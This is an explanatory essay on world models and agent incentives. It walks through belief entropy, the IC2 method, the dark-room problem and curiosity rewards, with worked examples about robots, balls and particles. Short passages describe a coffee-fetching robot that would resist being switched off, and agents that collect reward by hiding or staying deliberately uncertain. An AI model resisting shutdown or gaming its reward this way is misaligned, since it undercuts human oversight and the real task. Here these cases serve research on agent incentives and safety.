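# Why agents have no incentive to control what they do not model

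## Agents, world models and incentives

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually in pursuit of a goal or a score. Many agents rely on a world model, which predicts how the surroundings will change and how the agent's own actions will affect them. No world model covers everything, and an agent that judges its actions by its model has no reason to seek control over something the model leaves out. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) makes this point briefly while presenting IC2 (Intrinsic Control via Information Capture), a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. Engineers who want a robot to deal with moving things therefore have to include those things in its model, and they might try leaving out anything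 they want a system not to interfere with, such as its own off switch.

### A robot, a room and a ball

For example, a robot might be in a room with a ball that rolls from one marked place to the next around the edge. There are eight places, and the robot's camera covers four at a time, so the ball keeps rolling out of view.

The state is the full description of the room at one moment, including where the robot stands, which way its camera points and where the ball is. An action is something the robot can do, such as turning, driving or closing its gripper. An observation is what the camera captures, in this case an image of half the room. After each action, the room changes to a new state, partly by chance, and the robot receives a new observation. The robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines a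 policy as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability distribution over the next action. A rule that leaves nothing to chance is the special case in which one action gets all the probability.

The ball is a dynamic object, meaning anything in the environment whose state changes whether or not the agent acts. A cat or a person would also count, but the furniture would not.

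Because the camera misses half the room, the robot works under partial observability: its observations give it only partial information about the state. The standard mathematical description is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot finding its way around an office building. If the robot reacted only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in all corridors that look alike. To do better, it needs a memory of what it has seen and done. The description also fits software. *Belief Memory* (2026) cites recent work that treats language-model agents as acting under partial observability, and gives a user's preferences as an example of the hidden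 state.

### Belief and entropy

The robot does not have to store its whole history. It can keep a belief, which in this field means a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. The word is technical and implies nothing about a mind. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief makes the rest of the history redundant, since no further detail about the past would improve the estimate of the present state. Their rule for updating it is

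b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o after arriving in s′. The sum updates the old belief to account for any motion in the room. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that fit the new image, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

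Suppose something has covered the camera for so long that the ball has probability 1/8 of being in each of the eight places. The cover comes off, four places come into view, and the ball is in none of them. The probability for each of those four drops to zero. The chance of not seeing the ball was 1/2, so the probability for each of the other four rises to 1/8 ÷ 1/2 = 1/4.

Shannon entropy, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, puts a number on how spread out such a distribution is. The formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, and the unit is the bit. Krippendorff (2009), in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explains it as the average number of yes-or-no choices needed to pick one possibility out of the set. With the ball equally likely to be in any of eight places,

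H = −8 × (1/8) × log₂(1/8) = 3 bits.

Three well-chosen questions would find the ball: which half of the room it is in, which pair of places in that half, and which place in that pair. After the look at the empty half, four places remain and the entropy is 2 bits. Seeing the ball would have reduced the entropy to 0.

Looking at the ball lowers the entropy of the robot's belief about its position, and the ball's motion raises it again. If the ball is equally likely to roll one place left or right while the camera points elsewhere, a single step raises the entropy from 0 bits to 1. The robot can also keep the entropy down by stopping the ball. The entropy then stays at 0 bits wherever the camera points, because the ball remains where the robot left it. Kaelbling and colleagues make the related observation that the POMDP framework does not distinguish actions that gather information from actions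 that change the world, because in general every action does both.

### What the model leaves out

Kaelbling and colleagues start from a complete and correct model of how the world works, with a given list of possible states that includes the ball. An agent that learns from camera images has no such list. It has to build its own internal description, the latent state, and its belief is a distribution over latent states instead of true ones. Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish the two because their agent never observes the true state and works with a learned representation. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes other systems that also use a learned distribution over the latent state as the agent's belief. The learned description may leave out the ball.

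*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is, what it should predict or how to build it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition: an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Zhu's definition is much looser and includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The relevant part of an agent for questions about control is the part that predicts. It may be explicit, as a separate component that engineers built to predict, or implicit in a network that they trained only to act.

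Zhu and the Shanghai team do agree that a world model need not reproduce the whole world. Zhu gives the example of a model of the atmosphere, which captures the aspects that matter for forecasting the weather. We can therefore ask which objects any world model represents, and which of their motions. We can call this "model coverage".

A model can fail to cover the ball to different degrees. It may have no variable for the ball at all. It may represent the ball only while the camera sees it, or keep it frozen where it was last visible, a fault that *World Observer* (2026) finds in current video-generating models. In the last two cases, the agent has some representation of the ball but is wrong about what the ball does out of view.

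An agent is unaware of something when it has no variable for it, which is different from being uncertain about it. A robot that gives each of the eight places a probability of 1/8 is as uncertain as it can be about where the ball is, and its 3 bits of entropy reflect that it has something to find out. A robot with no variable for the ball has no distribution over the ball's position, so the ball adds 0 bits to its total. The ball would also add 0 bits if the robot had a variable for it and held it in its gripper, so entropy alone cannot distinguish an agent that is unaware of an object from one that has it fully under control.

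### Effect, ability and incentive

Whether the robot affects the ball, whether it can control the ball, and whether it has an incentive to control it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The thesis about objects missing from the robot's world model concerns only the incentive.

An agent can affect things it does not model. A robot that backs into the ball moves it, whatever its model contains. A change that an agent causes without any incentive to cause it is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. The paper is defining intention, which is closely related to incentive, and its test is whether the agent would still have reason to act if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Bob would have no reason to light the fire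 if the insurance money were certain to arrive, but he would still light it if the car were certain to burn. So the payment was his aim and the car's destruction was a side effect, even though he knew the car would burn.

An agent's ability is what it could bring about if it tried. One measure of ability is empowerment, which *Empowerment* (2013) defines as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later, that is, the most information the actions could transmit to the sensors. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts this at 0 bits if the actions do nothing and log₂ N bits if the agent can reliably produce any one of N distinguishable states. A robot that can put the ball in any of the eight places and see the result has 3 bits of empowerment over the ball's position, even if it never touches the ball. Empowerment is an imperfect measure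 of ability in the everyday sense, because it also depends on perception. A robot that could shove the ball around but never detect where it went would have 0 bits of empowerment over its position.

An agent has an incentive to control a variable only if doing so would affect what the agent is trying to achieve. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) divide the question of whether an agent would use its decision to control a variable into two parts: whether controlling the variable is useful and whether it is possible. A robot has no incentive, in their sense, to control a ball behind glass, even if moving the ball would be useful, because none of the robot's decisions can affect it. The robot also has no incentive to control a ball within reach that has no bearing on its goal, even if the best available route across the room knocks the ball aside every time.

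The claim that an agent has no incentive to control what it does not model is true only when the agent's own model determines whether control is useful and possible. Ward and colleagues note that a causal diagram of a decision can depict the world as the agent represents it or as it is. In their example, taken from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In a diagram of the facts, hitting the pedestrian served Louis's purpose. In a diagram of Louis's beliefs, it served no purpose, because the pedestrian and the uncle were separate people. Similarly, moving the ball might be easy for the robot and help it a great deal, so an observer who could see the whole room would say the robot had an incentive to move it, even if the robot's own model did not include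 the ball.

### Control as an end and control as a means

An agent can have an incentive to control the ball either because control is itself the goal or because a controlled ball is useful for something else. Rhinehart and colleagues give their agent no outside task. They reward it for keeping the entropy of its latent visitation low, which is their term for the average of its beliefs over time. Suppose the ball circles the room on a fixed timetable that the robot has learned. The robot always knows where the ball is, so its belief at each moment has 0 bits of entropy. Averaged over a full lap, though, the belief is spread evenly over all eight places and has 3 bits. Watching the ball will not lower that figure, but stopping it will, so this agent has a reason to stop the ball even if it has no further use for a stationary one.

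In the other case, the agent controls something as a means to an end. Ward and colleagues describe a coffee-fetching robot that has to get beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. These matter to the robot only because they help it deliver the coffee. A cleaning robot would have the same kind of reason to move a ball that blocked its path. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning a reason to influence a variable because doing so changes the agent's expected utility. Utility is the number that measures how well things have gone by the agent's goal.

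### The thesis and its premises

An agent that judges its actions by what happens in its world model has no incentive, whether as an end or as a means, to control a dynamic object that the model does not represent. This idea comes from Rhinehart and colleagues, who stated it for agents that seek control as an end. They illustrated it with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas particles and would have no incentive to gather them if it did not know they existed. For them, a model represents an object only if it captures that the object exists and how it moves, including when it is out of view.

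An agent with a goal scores an action a by its expected utility, Σ q(z | a) U(z), where z runs over the latent states, q(z | a) is the model's probability of z after action a, and U(z) is the utility of z. If nothing in z describes the ball, two actions that lead to the same q(z | a) get the same score, even if they affect the real ball differently. The IC2 agent uses an entropy instead of a utility, but that entropy also depends only on beliefs about z.

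The thesis that agents have no incentive to control what they do not model does not imply that they have an incentive to control whatever they do model. Bob's knowledge of the car, for example, does not give him an incentive to control it. Nor does the thesis imply that objects are safe from agents with no incentive to touch them, since such an agent may still crush an object.

The argument also depends on three premises that can fail. First, the agent must judge its actions by its model. If training rewards a robot for what happens in the actual room, its policy might learn to push balls aside even if it has no variable for a ball. Second, the object must be absent from the model. This is hard to establish when the latent state is learned and its parts carry no labels, because a variable that tracks whether the path is clear could serve the same purpose as a variable for the ball. Third,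 the object must stay absent, but an agent that keeps exploring will encounter new things, and its designers usually want it to learn about them.

To use the thesis as a safety measure, we also need an agent that can do its job despite the gap in its model. How much of the world an agent must model to perform well is partly a mathematical question, and Richens and colleagues, among others, have proved theorems about it.

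## The demon that does not know the particles exist

James Clerk Maxwell described his demon in 1867. It guards a door between two chambers of gas and lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber warms up and the other cools down, apparently without any work. This seems to break the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system should not fall. Rhinehart and colleagues introduce IC2 with a simpler demon that ignores speed. It watches particles bounce around a container with two compartments, and opens and closes a massless door until they are all on one side.

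### Sorting by side

This demon is closer to one in the physicist Leo Szilard's *On the Decrease of Entropy in a Thermodynamic System* (1929), as Rhinehart and colleagues point out in a footnote. Szilard's engine is a cylinder with a single molecule and a movable partition. If the demon knows which side the molecule is on, it can trap the molecule there and let its impacts drive the partition like a piston. If the demon does not know, a large collection of such cylinders can produce no useful mechanical energy, according to LibreTexts' *Maxwells Demon information and computing*. So the demon needs information before it can do anything useful with the door, and the information it has limits how much disorder it can remove.

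Physicists have long argued about how the second law survives Maxwell's demon. On the usual account, measuring the molecule need not produce any minimum amount of entropy, but erasing the demon's memory afterwards releases heat into the surroundings. Bub (2002) defends this account against critics in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* treats the question as part of a literature with many open problems. Rhinehart and colleagues also appeal to the entropy produced by processing information. They admit that their use of thermodynamics is informal, but their argument about incentives does not depend on it.

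Rhinehart and colleagues take two ideas from the physics. The first is that order is useful. The energy available for work is F = U − TS, where U is the internal energy, T the temperature and S the thermodynamic entropy, so lowering S while U and T stay the same leaves the demon with more energy to use on its surroundings. The second is that gathering particles reduces the number of states they visit. If a particle wanders evenly over eight cells, four in each compartment, confining it to one compartment lowers the entropy of its position over time from 3 bits to 2. The researchers expected that an artificial agent with an incentive to keep this kind of entropy low would gain control over its environment in a comparable way.

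### The argument in steps

All of this assumes the demon knows the particles exist. Rhinehart and colleagues remark that otherwise it would have no incentive to gather them.

A demon like that would be unaware of the particles, while Szilard's demon is only uncertain which side of the cylinder its particle is on. Before Szilard's demon looks, it gives each side a probability of 1/2, so it has 1 bit of entropy and a reason to look.

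For an agent that seeks low entropy, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent ranks its policies by a score that depends only on its beliefs about the latent state.
2. The latent state does not describe the particles, and the particles do not affect anything that it does describe.
3. The agent has an incentive to control the particles only if controlling them would change the score.

Two policies that differ only in what happens to the particles therefore lead to the same beliefs and earn the same score, so the agent has no incentive to control the particles.

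The argument holds only if the particles do not affect anything in the demon's model. Suppose the demon models the door but not the particles, and the particles keep knocking the door about. To the demon, the door would seem to move at random. If it discovered that some action steadied the door, it would have a reason to take that action, even if the action worked by stopping the particles.

The conclusion is also consistent with the agent having a reason to stay away from the particles. Going over to them changes the agent's own position, which its model probably includes. If that change worsens its score, the agent has an incentive to stay put. Rhinehart and colleagues say that an agent unable to encounter or represent dynamic objects could choose not to move.

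They also claim that an agent whose model captures the existence and motion of objects, even out of view, has an incentive to control them instead of avoiding them. The three premises do not establish this. It depends on which entropy the agent is trying to keep low, and on whether control can lower it enough to be worthwhile in the time available.

### Observations, beliefs and visitation

Rhinehart and colleagues compare three kinds of entropy using an outdoor scene with trees, changing weather and a goat that wanders in and out of the agent's view.

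If the agent minimises the entropy of its next observation, it looks for a place where little changes unpredictably. It can find one by avoiding the goat. The goat may be eating everything on the other side of the hill, but that does not make the agent's observations less predictable.

If the agent minimises the entropy of its belief, avoidance works less well. A goat that has wandered off could be in many places, so the agent's belief spreads out. The agent therefore has a reason to find the goat and keep watching it, which engineers call active state estimation. But an agent that always knows where the goat is has no further reason to stop it walking around.

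An agent that minimises the entropy of its latent visitation, the average of its beliefs over time, has a reason to find the goat and then keep it in one place, as with the ball that circled the room. In the illustration, the agent fences the goat in and later builds a house in which the weather hardly changes.

The difference between watching particles and stopping them is less sharp when the agent can't watch them all at once. In TwoRoom, an environment built by Rhinehart and colleagues, two particles move around a "busy" room next to an empty one. The agent sees only nearby cells, which makes it difficult to see both particles at once. It can "tag" a particle in view, which stops it permanently. Tagging one particle lets the agent look for the other without losing track of the first, so even an agent that minimizes only the entropy of its current belief can have an incentive to tag.

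### The dark room

Rhinehart and colleagues included an empty room in TwoRoom for an agent to hide in. They had an earlier method in mind, *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), which rewards an agent for reaching states that are familiar from the current episode, or run. The reward is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of the new state s according to a running model of the states visited so far. Berseth, Geng and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the full state, so a moving object affects the score wherever it is, and an agent in a changing environment has to do something about the changes. They acknowledge that the agent may find a trivial solution in a static environment.

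An agent with a limited view also has a trivial solution in a changing environment. If designers apply the same reward to what the agent observes, it can go into an empty room and stay there. The particles outside keep moving but no longer affect its reward. This happens even if the agent has an excellent model of the particles, because the reward depends on its observations, not on that model. So an agent can have no incentive to control an object because either its model or its reward leaves the object out.

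Neuroscientists and philosophers call this difficulty the dark-room problem. It arose as an objection to the free-energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston. According to the theory, organisms act to keep surprise low, where surprise means how improbable an organism's sensory input is, given its model of the world. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present the dispute as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, speaking as an information theorist, argues that an organism without substantive expectations should walk into the nearest dark room and never leave.

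Friston replies that surprise exists only in relation to expectations. A dark room produces sensations with low entropy, H(s), but the relevant quantity is H(s | m), the average surprise given the organism's model m. An animal that evolved to live in caves will find a dark room unsurprising, while one that expects a rich and changing environment will find it very surprising and leave. As Friston, Thornton and Clark set it out, Thornton worries that this sort of answer makes the principle true by definition if we can assume any expectations we like.

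The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith recently restated the objection. Lundh (2026) discusses his version in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* and sides with Friston. *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) offers another reply, arguing that an agent trying to keep its prediction errors low over a long period needs to learn about its surroundings first, and will leave the dark room to do so even if its errors rise for a while. The paper was answering critics who had cited people's fondness for rollercoasters and poetry, and it concedes that its approach might not explain those in detail.

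Friston's reply does not much help an agent like Berseth and colleagues' when the agent has a limited view, because its expectations come from the current episode. After enough time in the dark, it expects darkness. Rhinehart and colleagues solve this problem by having their agent calculate entropy from its beliefs about the latent state. While the agent hides, its belief about where the particles are stays spread out, which counts against hiding. They object to an earlier proof, by Friston and others, that the entropy of observations limits the entropy of the latent state. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations, which cannot hold if some things are out of view.

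This solution works only if the model includes the particles. Otherwise, the dark room is as attractive as ever.

### A hundred steps and one particle

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the length that Rhinehart and colleagues used in TwoRoom. At every step, a particle jumps at random to one of the eight cells around a fixed spot. The agent starts ten moves from that spot and cannot see the particle from its starting position.

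The agent could stay where it is. Or it could spend the first ten steps walking through ten different cells to the spot, then tag the particle and stand there for the last 90 steps. We want to know which policy gives the lower visitation entropy.

Suppose first that the latent state includes both the agent's position and the particle's. If the agent stays still, its position never changes and its belief about the particle is always spread evenly over eight cells, so the visitation entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

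If the agent goes to tag the particle, there are ten steps on which it is in a new cell and the particle could be in any of eight. That makes 80 combinations, each with a share of 1/800 in the average. The remaining 9/10 falls on a single combination, with the agent at the spot and the particle where the agent stopped it. The entropy is

0.1 × log₂ 800 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.96 + 0.14 = 1.10 bits.

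So this agent tags the particle.

Now remove the particle from the model and leave everything else as it was. The latent state is just the agent's position. Staying still gives 0 bits. Walking to the spot gives ten cells with a share of 1/100 each and one with a share of 9/10, so the entropy is

0.1 × log₂ 100 + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.66 + 0.14 = 0.80 bits.

This agent could stop the particle as easily as the other agent could, but it stays where it is because, in its model, the trip has a penalty of 0.80 bits and no benefit.

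An agent that represents the particle may still not tag it. If the episode had lasted 30 steps or fewer, the ten-step walk would have taken up too much of it, and the agent would have scored better by staying still. Berseth and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for a robot that goes through unfamiliar states to build a shelter and later benefits from more predictable surroundings.

The calculation also depends on measuring visitation within one episode. Rhinehart and colleagues define the latent visitation of a policy as an expected value, which would average over everything that might happen under that policy. But their agent averages its beliefs over the current episode only. They mention that the estimate could extend over several episodes, which would take more computation.

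Averaging over many episodes would reverse this result. The agent would stop the particle in different cells in different episodes, so the particle's position would still be spread evenly over eight cells. Tagging would then score 3.80 bits, against 3 for staying still. A demon that herded particles into the same compartment every time would do well on either measure, but an agent that can only freeze particles where it finds them does well only on the one-episode measure.

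The same choice comes up in research on agents that explore by maximising the entropy of the states they visit. *How to Explore with Belief* (Zamboni, Cirino and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the entropy of the expected distribution of states from the expected entropy of a single run, and uses the second because it is closer to practical applications.

### The rewards

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward at each step, and Rhinehart and colleagues define several. Here, qₜ is the agent's belief at step t, and q̄ is its latent visitation.

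The niche-creation reward is

Σ q_t(z) log q̄(z),

with the sum over all latent states z. It is high when the current belief falls on latent states that are already common in the episode, so it is the reward of Berseth and colleagues applied to beliefs instead of states. Averaged over an episode, with q̄ covering the whole episode, it equals −H(q̄) exactly. An agent that maximises this average therefore minimises the entropy of its latent visitation, which is the objective that Rhinehart and colleagues argue for.

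The certainty reward is −H(qₜ), the negative entropy of the current belief. The infogain reward measures how far the agent's belief after an observation differs from what its model predicted just before. An agent that disturbs its surroundings in a way it only partly understands might receive a lot of information while becoming less certain, which would raise its infogain reward but lower its certainty reward.

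Finally, the reward that gives IC2 its results under that name is

−KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) = Σ qₜ(z) [log q̄(z) − log qₜ(z)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is 0 if they are identical and positive otherwise. The IC2 reward is the niche-creation reward plus H(qₜ), so it includes a bonus for being uncertain.

To see what the bonus does, average the divergence over an episode of T steps:

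(1/T) Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ q̄) = (1/T) Σₜ Σ qₜ(z) log qₜ(z) − (1/T) Σₜ Σ qₜ(z) log q̄(z).

The first part on the right is the average belief entropy with a minus sign. In the second part, averaging the beliefs qₜ over time gives q̄ again, so that part comes to H(q̄). Hence

average KL = H(q̄) − average H(qₜ).

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, derives the general form of this identity and shows that the quantity is a mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Here the variables are the time step and the latent state. The average is 0 when the agent's belief is the same at every step, because knowing the time then reveals nothing about the latent state. This holds whether the agent is completely certain or completely ignorant.

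The particle example shows how much this matters. The table includes an extra policy, in which the agent walks to the spot and watches the particle for 90 steps without tagging it. All figures are averages in bits, calculated for a particle that spends equal time in each cell and a model that includes the particle.

| Policy | Belief entropy | Information gain | Visitation entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
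| Stay still | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Walk over and watch | 0.30 | 2.70 | 3.80 | 3.50 |
| Walk over and tag | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

An agent with the certainty reward is rewarded for low belief entropy, so it will walk over but will be indifferent between watching and tagging. An agent with the infogain reward will watch, because a particle that keeps jumping keeps providing information. An agent with the niche-creation reward will tag. An agent with the IC2 reward is rewarded for a low KL divergence, and its best policy is to stay still.

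The KL figures for staying and tagging, 0 and 0.80, equal the visitation entropies for the agent with no particle in its model. The bonus for uncertainty cancels the penalty for not knowing where the particle is. In this example, an agent that maximises the IC2 reward therefore has no more incentive to look for an unseen particle than an agent that is unaware of it. The reward differs from the objective that Rhinehart and colleagues argue for in how it treats unseen particles, the kind of object in the demon story.

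The result also holds if the agent compares its belief with the average so far, the only average available to it during an episode. The loss from tagging is then 0.66 bits per step instead of 0.80, but the loss from staying still is zero either way, the lowest possible for any policy.

Rhinehart and colleagues include the bonus to encourage exploration. They reason that an agent with some reward for broader beliefs might find a broader niche, instead of settling for the first predictable situation it comes across. That may well help while the agent is still learning. But a bonus for uncertainty encourages exploration only indirectly, since an agent can collect it by not looking.

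Zamboni and colleagues faced the opposite problem. They wanted an agent with partial observations to visit as many different states as possible, so they rewarded it for the entropy of the states it believed it had visited. The agent could increase that entropy by staying uncertain about where it was, an effect they call hallucination. To counter this, they subtracted a penalty for belief entropy. In grid worlds with poor observations, the penalty reduced hallucination and generally led the agent to visit a wider range of true states. Their method rewards visitation entropy and penalises belief entropy, whereas IC2 does the reverse.

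The best policy for a reward is sometimes one that its designers would not have wanted. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out the best policies for several rewards meant to promote exploration. Their test case is a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, the agent can either find out whether it will ring, after which a display goes dark, or keep the display on and never find out. The display shows random digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows, so the agent can learn nothing from it. Even so, with a standard bonus for rarely seen observations, every optimal policy over 64 steps or more keeps the display on. Rewards for surprising observations and for empowerment have the same result.

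Viteri and colleagues note that a result about optimal policies is not a claim about what happens in training. The same caution applies to IC2, whose agents did go and stop moving objects in the experiments. One likely reason is that it is hard for an agent to stay completely ignorant all the time. Once the particle is in view, the agent's belief changes every time the particle moves. An agent that started next to the particle and watched it for 100 steps would have an average KL of 3 bits, and tagging it at once would reduce that to 0. But if the agent could turn its camera away for good after a single look, the average would be only 0.03 bits, so it would have very little incentive to stop the particle instead of ignoring it.

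## How a moving object gets into a model, and how it is left out

The two agents in the particle example were given their models, one with the particle and one without. An agent that learns from camera images has to build its own model, and it may leave out a moving object. The agent may never come across the object, or the object may be too small to show up in the images. Training may favour a latent state that ignores the object, or the latent state may have too little capacity to represent it. Even an object that is included can drop out of the model when the camera turns away, unless the model keeps track of the object's uncertain motion.

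### The model in IC2

Rhinehart and colleagues use a latent state-space model with three parts, trained together. The first predicts the next latent state from the current one and the agent's action. The second corrects this prediction when the new image arrives, to give the agent's belief. The third reconstructs the image from the latent state. The latent state has 16 variables, each with 16 possible values.

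Training maximises the sum, over the steps of an episode, of

E[log p(oₜ | zₜ)] − E[KL(qₜ(zₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁))].

The first term is high when the latent state zₜ contains enough information to reconstruct the image oₜ. The second term is the same quantity as in the infogain reward, but here it penalizes any information that the model did not predict.

A model does better to encode an object in its latent state only if this improves the log-probability of the image by more than it adds to the penalty. Furniture adds little, because the model can predict where it will be after one observation. A particle that jumps at random among eight cells adds 3 bits at every step, so the model does better to ignore it unless encoding it improves the log-probability by more than 3 bits. The particle's unpredictability gives an agent a reason to stop it, but also increases the penalty for encoding it.

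### Coming across the object

The training data come from the agent's own behaviour, so an object missing from the model can stay missing. An agent that starts in the empty room of TwoRoom with no particles in its model has no reason to leave, and if it never leaves, it never collects an image with a particle in it.

Rhinehart and colleagues think random exploration may often be enough to get out of this trap, but instead of relying on it, they train a separate policy just to explore. In each round of training, the exploration policy and the control policy collect 20 episodes each, and the model learns from all 40. The control policy learns only from its own 20 episodes, so the exploration policy's episodes help it only by improving the model.

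The exploration policy is rewarded for disagreement among seven dynamics models, each of which predicts the next latent state. After each step, the reward is calculated from the probability each model had assigned to the latent state the agent now believes it is in. It is the variance of the logarithms of those seven probabilities. If all seven models assigned a probability of 1/8, the variance is 0, however surprising the outcome was. If four assigned 1/8 and three assigned 1/2, the base-2 logarithms are −3 and −1, and the variance is 0.98. The models tend to disagree more where they have had too little data, so the policy learns to go there.

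Disagreement is a substitute for model information gain, which is the amount an observation reveals about how the world works. Disagreement takes less computation, since calculating model information gain exactly would require a probability distribution over all the model's parameters. The infogain reward instead measures the information an observation gives about the current state.

For example, suppose an agent has just seen a particle in one of the eight cells. It thinks the particle is equally likely to follow either of two rules: move one cell clockwise, or jump at random to any of the eight. The entropy of the particle's next position is then 2.22 bits, and seeing the particle again removes all of it. Only 0.72 of those bits are information about the rule. The other 1.5 bits are the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the rule, since the first rule leaves 0 bits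 and the second leaves 3. Once the agent has worked out that the particle jumps at random, each new sighting still provides 3 bits about the particle's position but none about the rule.

### Curiosity and noise

An agent that seeks surprise can get stuck watching something random. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that keeps watching television static because it can never predict the next picture. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average surprise of an observation always splits, as it did in the example, into information about the environment's rules and noise that remains even when the rules are known, so an agent rewarded for surprise is rewarded for both.

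A reward for information about the current state has a similar fault. Rhinehart and colleagues found that their infogain agent kept its camera on a monster whose movements it could not predict. A reward for disagreement among models should avoid this, because seven models that have all learned that a particle jumps at random will agree.

Elmoznino and colleagues discuss two other remedies. One rewards learning progress, meaning how much better the model predicts an observation after learning from it. The other rewards changes in the probabilities the agent assigns to the rules the environment might follow. Neither rewards pure noise, but the first usually requires retraining the model repeatedly, and the second requires a list of possible rules and a calculation that is generally intractable.

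They therefore tried a sequence model that adapts to the examples in its input without retraining. They proved that no reward based on a finite number of its predictions can match the true information gain in every environment. The best practical reward they found compares how well the model predicts the rest of an episode with and without a particular observation. This reward is too high whenever one observation helps to predict the next even though the agent already knows the rules. For example, seeing a moving ball helps an agent predict where the ball will be in a moment, even if the agent has nothing left to learn about how balls roll. The error disappears in problems where the result of an action does not depend on the previous state, as when a scientist chooses which of several independent experiments to run.

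Disagreement cannot reveal an object that is missing from the latent state. The seven models in IC2 predict latent states, so they cannot disagree about a particle that those states do not describe. The exploration policy may still take the camera into the busy room for another reason, perhaps because the model has seen little of that room. The training objective then determines whether the particle gets into the model.

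### Small objects

In many world models, the error in redrawing an image is the sum of the squared errors of its pixels. A typical image is 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 in total. Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a white ball covers four pixels of a black background. If the model leaves out the ball but draws everything else correctly, its error is 4. If it includes the ball but gets the brightness of every pixel wrong by 1/32, its error is 4,096 × (1/32)² = 4. So by this measure, leaving out the ball is no worse than getting the brightness of every pixel wrong by about 3%.

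Predicting a moving ball is harder still. If the model draws the ball in the wrong place, its error is 8, since the ball is missing from one place and present in another. If eight places are equally likely, guessing one gives an average error of 7, which is worse than leaving the ball out. The best prediction is to draw the ball at brightness 1/8 in all eight places, but its average error is 3.5, only slightly better than drawing nothing.

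In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) trained STORM, a standard world model, on fights from the video game *Hollow Knight*. The model redrew the scenery accurately but left out both the player's character and the boss the player had to defeat. Its latent state may still have contained some information about the boss that did not show up in the redrawn images, because the STORM agent learned to fight well in some cases, though more slowly than an agent with a better model.

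For the better model, a person outlines the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames of the game. A vision network already trained to separate objects from backgrounds then finds them in all the remaining frames and summarises each object as a list of numbers. The world model has to predict these lists as well as the image, so a small ball's influence on training no longer depends only on how many pixels it covers.

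Zhang and colleagues tested this on 26 Atari games, training on 100,000 frames for each. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the average score rose from 114% to 135%. Most of the improvement came from the 13 games in which the vision network could reliably find all the relevant objects, where the average rose from 148% to 186%. In the other 13, it rose from 81% to 83%. The score in Pong went from 18 to 21. But the median over all the games hardly changed, some scores fell, and every version scored 0 in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road.

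The gains in Atari do not show that the standard model had been missing objects. Zhang and colleagues think the graphics are simple enough for standard models to capture the games almost perfectly. A more direct test randomly deleted the numbers describing the objects in Boxing and Pong, and gave the agent no other view of the game. The more reliably the agent received information about the objects, the better it played.

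### Rare events

*Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that Atari models are almost perfect. Liu and Tang had world models predict how a game would continue and compared the result with the real game under the same actions. Then they replaced a few of the predicted steps with real ones to see which steps caused errors in the predicted score. Across 44 pairings of a model with a game, replacing the steps where the player scored or the game ended removed a median of 70% of the error. The predicted images for those steps were about as good as for the others, so the usual measures of image quality would not have revealed the problem.

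Liu and Tang trained two models on the same data. One makes a single prediction for each frame, and the other is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image. The table gives the share of real scoring events that appeared at the right moment in each model's imagined games.

| Game | Single-prediction model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9% | 94% |
| Pong | 35% | 77% |
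| Breakout | 7% | 23% |
| Seaquest | 6% | 36% |

Mistiming does not explain most of the missing events. When Liu and Tang accepted events up to eight steps from the right moment, the first model's share in Freeway rose only from 9% to 15%.

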